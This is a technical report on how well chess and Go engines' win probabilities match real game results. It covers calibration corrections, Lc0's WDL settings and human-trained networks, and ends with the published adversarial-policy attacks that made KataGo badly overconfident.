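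The draw forecast is much less accurate. Only 4 to 5.5% of the games in Park's data ended in draws, depending on the rating band. For a level position with all the pieces on the board, Stockfish's September 2026 curve gives a draw a probability of about 96% and each side a 1.8% chance of winning. On these games, that forecast would have a log loss of about 3.8, compared with 1.1 for a forecast that gave each result a probability of one third. Both Stockfish and the Lichess players average close to half a point from such positions, so the expected score does not reveal the error.

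### Why players choose their openings matters

Park's result doesn't prove that the positions themselves cause the skew, because nobody assigned the players to them. Someone who enters a particular gambit has often studied it, while the opponent may be seeing it for the first time, and the prepared player will score better than their rating predicts. Subtracting the family average removes this effect for whole openings but not for narrower lines within them.

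The clock data fit that explanation. In the positions with large replicated skews, the side that does worse spent about 4.2 seconds on its next move and the side that does better spent 2.5, after Park adjusted for time control and move number. In comparable positions with little skew, the figure was 3.2 seconds. The side that does better therefore moves faster than normal, as a player who already knows the reply would. But it would also move faster if the position were easier for it.

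To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to assign players at random to both sides of each position, and Park has pre-registered a study of that kind. The cause makes little difference to a reader who wants to predict ordinary Lichess games, since the same sort of players will go on choosing these lines. It matters to a player deciding whether to take up the opening, who can learn the preparation but can avoid an inherently awkward position only by playing something else.

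### Predicting human results in Go

The first published comparisons of a Go network with human results were by-products of building stronger programs. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional without a handicap on the full board. They initially trained its value network on complete human games from KGS, an online Go server. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When forecasts and results run from 0 to 1, always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, so the network did worse than that on new games. It had memorised results, because consecutive positions differ by one stone and share a single winner.

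To fix this, the AlphaGo team took 30 million positions from 30 million separate self-play games. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, both from self-play. The team also sampled positions from human expert games and plotted the error by stage of the game. On these positions, a single evaluation by the network predicted the result more accurately than the average of 100 quick playouts with AlphaGo's fast move-picker.

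AlphaGo Zero made a cleaner comparison possible because it was trained without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it on professional games and compared it with a network of the same design trained on the KGS games, which are mostly by amateurs. The self-taught network had an error of 0.177 and the human-trained one 0.207. On new amateur games, the human-trained network's error was 0.185. The paper's main text says the human-trained network predicted professional results better, but its table of errors contradicts this. That sentence may refer to predicting professional moves, which the human-trained network did more accurately (54.3% against 49.0%).

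The comparison is not entirely fair to the human-trained network, because the researchers gave game results only a hundredth of their normal weight in its training to prevent memorisation. Still, the other network forecast professional games reasonably well even without human training data. The larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days instead of three, had a slightly higher error of 0.180. This would be expected if stronger engines forecast games that resemble human ones less and less, but a difference of 0.003 between two training runs is weak evidence. Like the value loss in self-play, these errors are a poor measure of calibration by themselves.

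### What exists for KataGo

In June 2020 a member of the Life in 19x19 forum proposed a direct test in *Has anyone done human/bot winrate correlation 'experiments'?* The idea was to sample positions from online amateur games, have Leela or KataGo evaluate them, and count, at each rank, how often a side given a 70 to 75% chance of winning goes on to win. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a reliability curve for KataGo on professional, amateur or handicap games.

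Most of the work needed to test the estimate on professional games is already done. For *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, Gao, Zhang and Li (2022) ran KataGo on 98,525 professional games from 1950 to 2021, which took about 40 days on one graphics card. The dataset contains KataGo's estimated win rate for every move, the game results, and each player's rating at the time. With one position from each game and ten equal bins, you could measure each bin's win frequency to within about 1 percentage point.

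Gao and colleagues gave each move 100 visits, but repeated the analysis with 1,000 whenever the win rate moved by more than 10 percentage points or the score by more than 5 points. Because the amount of search therefore depends on the forecasts themselves, a clean test would recompute them all at one search setting. It should also split the games by period. Gao and colleagues found that professionals' average loss of win rate per move fell after AlphaGo appeared, so a lead in 2020 was probably safer than the same lead in 1980.

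For now, the empty board allows a rough comparison. Black's win rate in the professional games in Go4Go's database was about a third as far from 50% as Leela Zero's estimate. This agrees with the flattening in chess, but it comes from a single position and a different engine.

The evidence for amateurs is indirect. *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go* (Neubauer, 2024) defines the win rate as the chance of winning between equally matched opponents who may make mistakes, to separate the position from the players' skill. Assuming equal strength is not enough, because the same ten-point lead is far safer between two professionals than between two beginners. Neubauer also remarks that human blunders quickly make a game look decided, after which even bad moves hardly change the win rate, which suggests the same problem.

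The thesis does show how much the ratings matter. It compares Glicko-2, a standard rating system, with a model trained to estimate players' strength from their recent moves, using KataGo's internal representation of the positions. Both predicted the results of games on the Online Go Server with a log loss of about 0.58, without using any information about the game being predicted. An engine evaluating an empty board can't do much better than 0.69, the log loss of a coin flip, because it has no information about the players. Early in an amateur game, then, a rating gap may predict the result better than the position does.

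According to KataGo's author, lightvector, players can learn what one network's percentages mean for their own games, but not if the network is so much stronger than they are that its estimate jumps to 95% after a small opening mistake. The kind of mistake matters too. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using a network trained on human moves to distinguish between two errors that the engine rates as equally bad, when players of a given rank would usually find the right move in one case and miss it in the other. This difference is the Go counterpart of Park's skew, although nobody seems to have measured its effect on results.

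Handicap games would be the hardest test, but both Gao and colleagues and Neubauer excluded them. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, meant to give both players an even chance. In the formula above, the rating gap cancels the advantage on the board, but the engine's forecast assumes equal players, so it should strongly favour the weaker player from the first move. The 2016 AlphaGo tests show how large the error can be, though only in games between programs. AlphaGo gave its opponents four free moves and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

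## Adjusting the estimate to the players

Engines overstate a club player's chances fairly consistently, so testers can correct the error. They can fit a correction to finished games, rescale the network's output inside the engine, as Lc0 does, or switch to a network trained on human games.

### Fitting a correction to finished games

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, uses a single number $T$. It divides the log-odds of the forecast $p$ by $T$ to get the corrected probability $q$:

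$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $T$ is above 1, every forecast moves towards 50%. (This temperature is unrelated to the one that randomises moves in training games.) The formula fits the Lichess players rated about 1500 in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* quite well. At move 30, $T = 2$ turns forecasts of 55%, 65% and 75% into 53%, 58% and 63%, while the players scored 52%, 57% and 64%. At move 15 the players converted their advantages less often, so $T$ has to be about 3.5. That gives 51%, 54% and 58%, while the players scored 51%, 55% and 58%. A single temperature for the whole game would be wrong for part of it. These values of $T$ were chosen using the same scores, so new games would probably match less closely.

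Logistic fitting, or Platt scaling, can add a constant to correct a constant bias towards White, which temperature scaling can't remove because it always maps 50% to 50%. Adding a term for the rating gap as well gives the formula from the section on human games, which requires both players' ratings. The slope also has to vary with rating level, a difficulty that lecture notes from the University at Buffalo raise for chess evaluations in general. Park estimated the effect of ratings from the data instead of using the standard Elo formula, partly because Lichess uses a different rating system and partly because the value of a rating gap changes with the players' level and the time control.

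The corrected forecasts in Keren's comparison come from isotonic regression, which sorts the positions by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecast scored lower. If positions forecast at 60% scored 53% and an equal number forecast at 61% scored 51%, both groups get a corrected forecast of 52%. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve. But if the top step contains only wins, its corrected forecast is 100%, and the first loss there makes the log loss infinite.

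Flexible corrections need more games than simple ones. With one position per game and forecasts spread evenly from 20% to 80%, 1,000 games are enough to estimate a slope of 0.5 to within about 0.17, and 10,000 games are enough to estimate it to within about 0.05. An isotonic curve with ten equal steps would have 1,000 of those 10,000 positions in each step, so each step would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling calibrated image classifiers as well as more flexible methods, or better.

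The tester should fit any correction method on one set of games and compare the log loss before and after correction on a second set. The two sets should have no games in common, and preferably no players. Park fitted the rating model on only one of the two account groups and applied it unchanged to the other, where its predictions stayed close to the actual scores. If the tester uses the second set to choose between methods, they need a third set for the final score.

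Draws cause a further problem in chess. For three outcomes, temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to 1. With $T = 1.5$, a forecast of 28% win, 58% draw and 14% loss becomes 31%, 50% and 19%. The draw remains the most likely result at any $T$, and its probability never falls below one third. In Park's data, only about one Lichess game in twenty ended in a draw, so no temperature can correct this forecast for those players.

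### Lc0's centre and spread

Lc0 0.30, released in 2023, adjusts the three probabilities with two numbers that have a simple interpretation. Imagine that each game from a position produces a number, which is a centre $\mu$ plus a random error whose size depends on a spread $s$. White wins if the number is above +1, loses if it is below −1, and otherwise draws. If the errors follow a logistic curve, the probabilities are

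$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\mu)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+\mu)/s}}, \qquad D = 1-W-L$$

Solving these for $\mu$ and $s$ takes two logarithms:

$$a = \ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{L}-1\right),\quad b = \ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{W}-1\right),\quad s = \frac{2}{a+b},\quad \mu = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

A forecast of 28% win, 58% draw and 14% loss gives $a = 1.815$ and $b = 0.944$, so $s = 0.725$ and $\mu = 0.316$. At $\mu = 1$ White wins exactly half of the games, which is what +1.00 means in Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish's fitted curve has the same form, with $\mu = x/a$ and $s = b/a$, where $x$, $a$ and $b$ are the symbols in Stockfish's formula and not the values above.

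The model is older than Lc0. Ajedrecista showed in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* that the spread is a constant divided by "drawelo", a measure of drawishness that chess programmers already used to compare engines. Another forum member traced the two curves to the rating program Bayeselo. ChessEngineLab measures a position's sharpness, or how easily either side can go wrong, by the square of the spread. The simpler ratio $WL/D$ ranks positions in the same order.

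Weaker players make larger errors, so the adjustment widens the spread. Multiplying the spread by 1.5 raises it from 0.725 to 1.087. Converting back with the same centre gives White a 35% chance of winning, 42% of drawing and 23% of losing. White's expected score falls only from 57% to 56%, but the risk of losing rises from 14% to 23%.

A rating gap shifts the centre, $\mu$. If White is also rated 100 points above Black, its expected score on the Elo scale rises from 56% against an equal opponent to 69%. To produce that score with the wider spread, $\mu$ has to rise from 0.32 to about 1.07, which gives 52% win, 35% draw and 13% loss. There are other ways to choose the shift, and Lc0 uses its own conversion. Its developers call the shift contempt because it makes the engine play for a win against a weaker opponent instead of accepting a draw.

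In a level position $\mu = 0$, so the draw rate $D$ determines the spread, $s = 1/\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$, and the players in this report can be compared on one scale. The grandmaster figures come from *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a blog post on classical games from the last ten years. They are calculated as if the starting position were level, which changes the spread by only about 0.02.

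| Games | Draw rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish against itself | 98.7% | 0.20 |
| Players rated 2750, classical | 67% | 0.62 |
| Players rated 2600, classical | 60% | 0.72 |
| Lc0's networks, own forecast for the start | 58% | 0.75 |
| Lichess players rated 1000 and above | 4–5.5% | 9–12 |

Lc0's unadjusted forecast for the starting position is close to the results of grandmasters rated 2600, probably because its training games contain random moves. It differs greatly from the results of most people who use the program.

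### Settings a user has to supply

Lc0 multiplies the spread by a factor that compares the target players' draw rate with the network's own. The user can enter the target draw rate directly or give an Elo rating, from which the program estimates it. Leela Chess Zero's announcement doesn't give the formula for this estimate, which is in the program's code. According to Lc0's *Releases*, version 0.31 changed the Elo model to match human ratings better, so the same rating can give different percentages before and after the change. The table combines the announcement's advice for analysing a finished game with the defaults in Lc0's *Engine parameters*.

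| Setting | Value to enter | Default, or effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| WDLDrawRateReference | The network's draw rate at the start, about 0.58 for strong networks in 2023 | The default is 0.50; too low a value leaves too many draws |
| WDLCalibrationElo | White's rating, adjusted for the time control | The default of 0 leaves the spread unchanged |
| Contempt | White's rating minus Black's | A wrong sign favours the weaker player |
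| ContemptMode | White's side | Choosing Black's side reverses the rating gap |
| WDLEvalObjectivity | 0 | The default of 1 takes most of the contempt out of the displayed evaluation |

A wrong draw rate is easy to overlook because the output still looks reasonable. Suppose the network's draw rate is 58% and the players would draw 41.5% of games from a level position. The correct factor is then 1.5, but with the default draw rate of 0.50 it is only 1.24, and Lc0 forecasts 49% draws. Smaller mistakes matter less. Sadler's blog post *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* includes a correction from an Lc0 developer, who changed the draw rate for one network from 0.58 to 0.63 but expected little difference. For the same players, using the uncorrected value would raise the forecast draw rate by about 4 points.

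The ratings refer to blitz and rapid games, and the Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) project suggests adding 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. A 2600 player should count as 2700 in a game with four times the thinking time of a rapid game. Sadler notes that the same contempt has a stronger effect at lower ratings, so the rating matters even when the gap is fixed. The estimate also needs adjusting for games between engines. For one tournament, Lc0's operators set the rating to 3600 and the contempt to zero, which narrows the spread.

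The formulas break down when a forecast gives a draw almost no chance, because $a$ and $b$ nearly cancel and the spread grows without limit. Lc0 therefore caps the spread, and since version 0.31 users have been able to change the cap.

### Does the adjusted forecast match real results?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reliability curve for Lc0's adjusted probabilities. The closest work is *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a blog post that compares graphs of Lc0's estimates for Vidit against Carlsen at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Setting the rating to 2800 lowered the estimated draw probability throughout the game, and a contempt of 100 in Black's favour raised Carlsen's estimated winning chances. Both changes are in the expected direction, but one game can't show whether their size is right, and the blogger left a check against real results for later.

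The blogger expected fewer draws because even the best grandmasters make more mistakes than Lc0. In classical chess, though, players rated 2750 draw 67% of their games with each other, more than the 58% in the raw forecast. To match that rate, the adjustment would have to narrow the spread. The classical figure doesn't prove the setting wrong, because the Vidit–Carlsen game was rapid, and draws are probably rarer in rapid chess.

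A simple first test would be to enter players' ratings in Lc0 and compare its estimates for the starting position with published figures. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games* treats moving first as worth 35 rating points and predicts 35.6% wins, 52.8% draws and 11.6% losses for a 2600 player with White against a 2550 player. For weaker players, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) fitted a smooth surface to the results of classical games from before the Covid pandemic. When the players' ratings average 1700, White wins 39% of games at equal ratings, 60% when rated 200 points higher and 23% when rated 200 points lower. This test would check how the adjustment handles ratings, but not how it handles an advantage on the board.

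For club players, a single spread probably can't fit both the draws and the scores. Reducing the draw rate from 58% to 5% requires multiplying the spread by about 13. That changes a forecast of 55% win, 40% draw and 5% loss, an expected score of 75%, to 50% win, 5% draw and 44% loss, an expected score of 53%. But the Lichess players with a corrected forecast of 75% scored 58 to 64%. The two forecasts come from different engines, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 5 to 11 points is large. Amateurs' low draw rate seems to have causes other than the size of their errors, such as playing on in positions where grandmasters would agree a draw. A logistic fit with a separate term for draws would avoid this problem.

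Lc0's search also stays at full strength after the adjustment, and the Leela Chess Zero project warns that it will still find combinations that players at the chosen rating would miss. If a position is winning only because of such a combination, the forecast for a 1500 player remains too high. The forecast errs the other way in simple positions that are hard for people. In a 2010 rook ending between Ponomariov and Carlsen, White was under pressure for a long time and finally had only one drawing move, but Lc0's unadjusted graph showed little danger. Widening the spread changes all positions with the same forecast in the same way, so it can't reproduce skews specific to a position. It also can't correct the forecast for positions that the network misjudges completely, which adversaries exploit.

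### Networks that learn from human results

A network doesn't need a correction if it is trained to predict the results of human games and receives the players' ratings as input. Several chess models built mainly to predict human moves also have a value head that works this way.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia-2 on 169 million rapid games from Lichess, including many between players of very different strength. The network takes the board and a rating category for each player as input, and its value head gives only an expected score. They divided these forecasts into 100 equal bins and plotted them against the actual results, which is close to a reliability curve. But they report no calibration error and no separate curves by rating, so errors at different levels could cancel. All players rated above 2000 share one category, so the model gives a 2100 player and a 2600 player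 the same chances from the same position against the same opponent.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million blitz games that takes both players' ratings as input on a continuous scale. Its value estimates correlated with results about as well as those of Stockfish after a million search nodes, and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Allie knows the ratings. The correlation doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated, because halving them all would leave it unchanged but make the forecasts much too cautious. The paper also reports a "skill calibration error" of 49 Elo points, but this measures how closely Allie's playing strength matched that of its human opponents over 7,483 games, not how well its value estimates were calibrated.

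*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent of these models, Maia-3, which takes both players' ratings on a continuous scale and gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Its 5-million-parameter version predicted the correct result for 62.8% of the positions in a test set of human blitz games, with a value loss of 0.736. If 5% of those games were draws, forecasting the overall shares of the three results for every position would give a log loss of about 0.86. A similar 4-million-parameter network, trained on Lc0's self-play games, predicted 89.0% of results correctly on its own test set, with a value loss of 0.562.

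Human results are harder to predict, so the lower accuracy doesn't indicate poor calibration. The two losses aren't comparable either. With three outcomes, a calibrated forecaster that is right 89% of the time can't have a log loss above 0.42, so the figure of 0.562 must include something else, probably the search values that Lc0 mixes into its labels. These figures don't show whether Maia-3's forecasts match results at each rating level. This would be easy to test, because the model already exists and Lichess publishes its games every month.

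All three models learned from online games at one type of time control, rapid for Maia-2 and blitz for the others, so they would need a new test, and perhaps a fitted correction, before anyone used them on classical tournament games.

### Playing the position out with imitations

Another way to estimate two players' chances is to have programs that imitate them play many games from the position and count the results. This method doesn't use the value head, and it accounts for mistakes typical of the players' level, which a correction to the engine's estimate can't do.

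In Go, the natural tool is KataGo's human-trained network, released in July 2024, which learned to predict the moves of players of all ranks and many periods. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum announcement, users can choose the rank it imitates, or professional play by year back to 1800. It normally runs alongside the usual network, according to KataGo's release notes, which include an example configuration for 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur rank. Depending on the settings, KataGo can play like a person of that rank or keep its strength and choose human-looking moves.

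To turn the move predictions into a win probability for two 5-kyu players, a tester could have the imitation play both sides of a position about 1,000 times and count the wins. KataGo's *Analysis Engine* advises entering the real moves that led to a position instead of placing the stones directly, partly because the network may use the move history in its predictions.

The result depends on whether the imitation plays at its nominal rank. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a beginner who estimated their rank at 18 to 20 kyu reported regularly beating the model set to 10 kyu, which should be about eight to ten ranks stronger. This is one player's experience, and the player wondered whether a wrong setting was the cause. If the imitation does play below its rank, the simulated games would contain too many mistakes and make a lead look less safe than it is.

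KataGo also has a setting for unequal opponents, the playout doubling advantage. A value of 1 makes the network evaluate positions as if one side would search twice as much as the other. No published table converts a difference in human ranks into doublings, so a tester would have to estimate the conversion from handicap games.

The clearest test of simulated human games comes from chess. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, built models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, without using any games the eight had played against each other. Each pair of models played 10,000 games for each version of the method, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games. One method replaced each player's rating in the network's input with a learned set of numbers. It brought the shares of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones than a general model of elite players did.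 Another method, which adjusted the choice among the five most likely moves, mainly made the openings more like those in the real games.

Each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games, so chance alone limits how closely the simulated results can match the real ones. If half of 25 games are draws, the observed draw rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Hanna also had to use Stockfish to make the models' weaker moves less likely, cutting the odds of a candidate move by a factor of about 7 for each pawn it lost. The simulated players never resign or agree to a draw, although elite players often do both, so the method can get the draw rate wrong even when it predicts the moves well.

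## Testing the estimate against an opponent trained to beat the engine

Human mistakes flatten an engine's reliability curve, but the favoured side still tends to win. Against an opponent trained to beat one particular engine, the side that engine favours can lose most of the time. In 2023, researchers reported that KataGo, at a setting far stronger than any human, lost 97% of its games to a program that amateurs can beat. For most of a typical game against that program, KataGo put its own chance of winning above 99%.

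### Training the adversary

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, whose final version was published in 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. They kept this victim network fixed. The adversary was a much smaller network that started with random weights and played only against the victim. It trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

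When the adversary searches, it uses its own network on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities that KataGo's network gives to each move. The adversary therefore plans around the moves KataGo is likely to play, including its mistakes. This requires being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not reading or changing its weights.

The adversary started as a random network, which almost always loses to KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, a threshold they later raised to three quarters. Once the adversary had reached the strongest network, they increased that network's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits a move. The adversary played about one million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's own training,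 but used about 14% as much compute because KataGo's long searches were so demanding.

The finished adversary, using 600 visits a move, won 973 of 1,000 games (97.3%) against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It was nonetheless a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modeled these human opponents as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have helped much.

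Correcting for the players' ratings, which is essential in human games, would make KataGo's forecast worse here. The adversary has a beginner's rating, so the correction would move KataGo's 99% even closer to 100%. Rating systems are built on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones, which is not true of this adversary.

### The attack in one game

In Go, the empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. Stones that cannot be saved from capture are called dead, even while they are still on the board. The cyclic attack uses stones that look dead to capture a group that looks safe.

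Wang and colleagues published a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits. White's first moves were poor, and KataGo's estimate of Black's win probability passed 90% before move 10. A strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, where such a group is normally dead. Elsewhere, White played mostly near the edges and left the centre to Black.

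At move 74, White began to use the dead stones as part of an encirclement. Black's stones around them linked up into a ring, or cyclic group, and over more than 100 moves White surrounded the ring from outside. The researchers suspect that Black's strength in the area helped White, because KataGo could ignore several of White's moves there as harmless.

Until move 189, Black, the victim, could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple enough that a person with a few months' experience might have found them. After move 189, White could capture the ring whatever Black did, and Black could no longer win with best play on both sides. The game continued for another 109 moves.

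KataGo's author, David Wu, has suggested that the blind spot comes from how the network counts liberties. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer passes information only between nearby points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass partial counts from stone to stone and add them up. If the group contains no loop, each liberty's count reaches a given stone by only one route and the total is correct. In a ring, the counts can circle back, so the network may add the same liberties several times and could rate a ring with five liberties as safe as one with fifteen.

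Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring by changing one or two stones to break it without changing the best moves or the winner. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The researchers also found a few channels in the network's 26th layer that reacted strongly to the change. This confirms that the ring matters, but it doesn't establish that double counting is the reason.

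### KataGo's estimate during the attack

Wang and colleagues recorded both programs' win-probability estimates at every turn. KataGo's typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then dropped sharply, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme, because its network had been trained on games against KataGo and so was evaluating the kind of game it had been trained on.

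The researchers then plotted the log loss of KataGo's estimate at 4,096 visits over the course of the game. One curve averages the games the adversary won, a second averages the games KataGo won, and a third shows ordinary self-play for comparison. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 99% forecast of a KataGo win produces a very high loss in games KataGo lost and a very low one in games it won.

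In the games the adversary won, KataGo's log loss stayed high for most of the game and fell close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Both programs usually go on playing elsewhere on the board after the ring is captured. During those moves KataGo correctly predicts that it will lose, so its log loss is low, but this doesn't show that it detected the danger 40 moves ahead. If the estimate drops about one move before the capture, as the researchers often saw, the captures must typically come some 40 to 50 moves before the end.

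In some games, the estimate swung back and forth before settling. In one game, which the researchers chose at random, KataGo's win probability changed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272. The players were fighting a ko, a shape in which they take turns capturing a single stone and must play elsewhere before recapturing. If the ring's safety depended on the ko, each capture could have reversed the outcome that KataGo's search found.

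Large swings are themselves evidence of miscalibration if they happen often. Since an accurate win probability equals the average of its later values, its changes on different moves are uncorrelated, and their squares add up, on average, to the variance of the final result:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the forecast at the start and the last $p$ is the result, 0 or 1. The right-hand side is never more than 0.25, and is 0.01 when the forecast starts at 99%. A single fall from 95% to 5% adds 0.81 to the sum, and a fall, a recovery and a second fall add 2.43. One such game could be bad luck, but if the average sum over many games were well above 0.25, the forecasts could not be calibrated.

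### What the lost games can prove

The high curve for lost games is not enough to show that KataGo was overconfident, because the researchers sorted the games by result. Even a perfectly calibrated engine has a high log loss in the games it loses after giving itself a high chance of winning. If it gives itself a 99% chance in each of 1,000 games and loses 10, its log loss in those 10 is 4.6, the same as for an engine that gives itself 99% and always loses.

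KataGo's estimates were far too high against this opponent. It won only 27 of the 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. Suppose its estimate at move 100 was above 99% in $N$ of those games. Even if they included all 27 wins, KataGo won at most $27/N$ of them, or 5.4% if $N = 500$. A 99% forecast could be right only if $N$ were about 27, but KataGo's estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game.

If KataGo had estimated its win probability at exactly 99% in all 1,000 games, its average log loss would have been 4.48, compared with 0.056 for a calibrated 99% forecast.

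In ten games that a Go expert on the team reviewed, KataGo's 99% forecast came true partly because the adversary made mistakes, so KataGo's 27 wins don't mean that it judged those positions better. The adversary had lost all ten to KataGo at 1,600 visits, and in each it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and KataGo saved the group. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, usually with moves that a player far ahead would make anyway.

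Wang and colleagues did not publish a reliability curve over all the games, won and lost. The KataGo networks and many of the game records are public, so a tester could make one if the published records included every game of a match. The tester should sample positions from before most captures, because positions from the last 40 moves of each game would make KataGo look much better calibrated.

### Two different errors

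Before the last winning chance, KataGo's position is won under perfect play, so an estimate of 99% is close to correct for the position. It is badly wrong as a forecast of the game, because KataGo does not play perfectly and wins only about 3% of its games against this adversary. After the last winning chance, the estimate is wrong both for the position and as a forecast.

| Stage of a game that KataGo loses | With perfect play | Against this adversary | KataGo's typical estimate |
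|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo leads, and the ring can still escape | 100% | about 3% | over 99% |
| The ring can't escape, but is still on the board | 0% | close to 0% | over 99% until about the last move |
| After the capture | 0% | close to 0% | close to 0% |

The second row is not exactly zero because the adversary sometimes misses the capture. If it missed the capture in 40% of KataGo's 27 wins, the share in the reviewed games, KataGo won from about 11 lost positions and lost from 973. Its chance of winning from a lost position would then have been about 1%, while its estimate was over 99%. This figure is rough because it relies on ten games played at a different number of visits.

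The expert also measured how long the second stage lasts. The researchers drew 25 games at random from each of two settings and found the last winning chance in each game. They then counted the moves until the adversary could capture the ring by the fastest route, including any delaying moves KataGo had played. The average was 6.4 moves (standard deviation 2.9) against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves (standard deviation 2.7) against KataGo at 10 million visits.

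With 25 games in each group, the difference of two moves has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The games at 1,600 visits also came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. The researchers think that the final version learned to set traps further ahead because its later opponents searched more. A longer trap is harder for a search to detect, although more visits help KataGo find the saving move in many positions.

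The second stage is short compared with the first. In the published game, KataGo's estimate was above 90% from about move 10, and its position remained winning until move 189. If the capture then took the average six moves, only about 3% of the misleading estimates came after KataGo's last chance to win. Most of the high log loss therefore comes from positions that KataGo evaluated correctly. The forecast is bad mainly because KataGo will later misjudge the ring, and its estimate doesn't account for that.

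At move 150, KataGo gives Black a 99% chance of winning. Black is winning at that point, and a human player could go on to defend the ring. Shortly after move 189, the estimate is still 99% but is now wrong, so someone relying on it to review the game would miss the move that lost. Nobody has proved where the last winning chance lies in any of these games. Its location rests on the judgement of one expert, who chose the positions for a related experiment partly because their good and bad moves were easy to tell apart.

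KataGo's results against itself would be a third outcome to compare the estimate with, but nobody seems to have counted them from positions with a doomed ring. A second copy of KataGo would have the same blind spot and might not capture the ring, so Black could still win some of these games. KataGo's developer later started a small share of its training games from such positions, which changed the network's estimates for them. That suggests the old estimates did not match self-play results either.

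In a position that the team built by hand, Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games. A small error rate is enough to explain this, because Black has to reply correctly many times in a row. If Black needed 20 correct replies and missed each with a probability of 2.5%, it would win about 60% of the games. The correct estimate for Black is therefore 100% with perfect play and 60% in self-play.

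### A complete count from the passing attack

For their first adversary, Wang and colleagues published a count that covers both wins and losses. This adversary exploited a different weakness in KataGo, which played without search. Under the computer rules that the researchers used, a game ends when both players pass, and the program scores the board as it stands. An area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. People would normally agree to remove hopeless stones before scoring, but the computer rules do not allow that. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional settings for human-style scoring.

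The adversary secured one corner and left a few weak stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, although those stones kept most of its territory from counting, and the adversary won by passing too.

KataGo passed too early in 247 of 250 games and lost all of them. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, its raw value was above 99.5% in every game, but it won only 1.2% of them, so the calibration gap is at least 98 percentage points. Its log loss was at least 5.2, while a forecast of 1.2% in every game would have scored 0.065. Each game supplies one position, so no two forecasts share a result.

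KataGo also forecast that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.3. The adversary's network was far more accurate, forecasting its own chance of winning at 98.6% when the true figure was 98.8%. A network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions correctly if its training games include them, which supports the researchers' view that KataGo failed because similar positions had hardly ever come up in self-play.

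The forecast was almost certainly right until KataGo passed. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, it won all 1,600 games against this adversary. The attack also stops working once KataGo uses at least 32 visits per move, so this count applies only to the raw value or very short searches. The cyclic attack also works against long searches, so its missing reliability curve matters more.

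### People using the same attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot and the strongest on KGS at the time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move.

The method has the same stages as the adversary's. The human player first builds a small group, and the engine forms the ring by surrounding it. The player then surrounds the ring and closes off its escape before the engine defends it. Throughout, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will decide the game.

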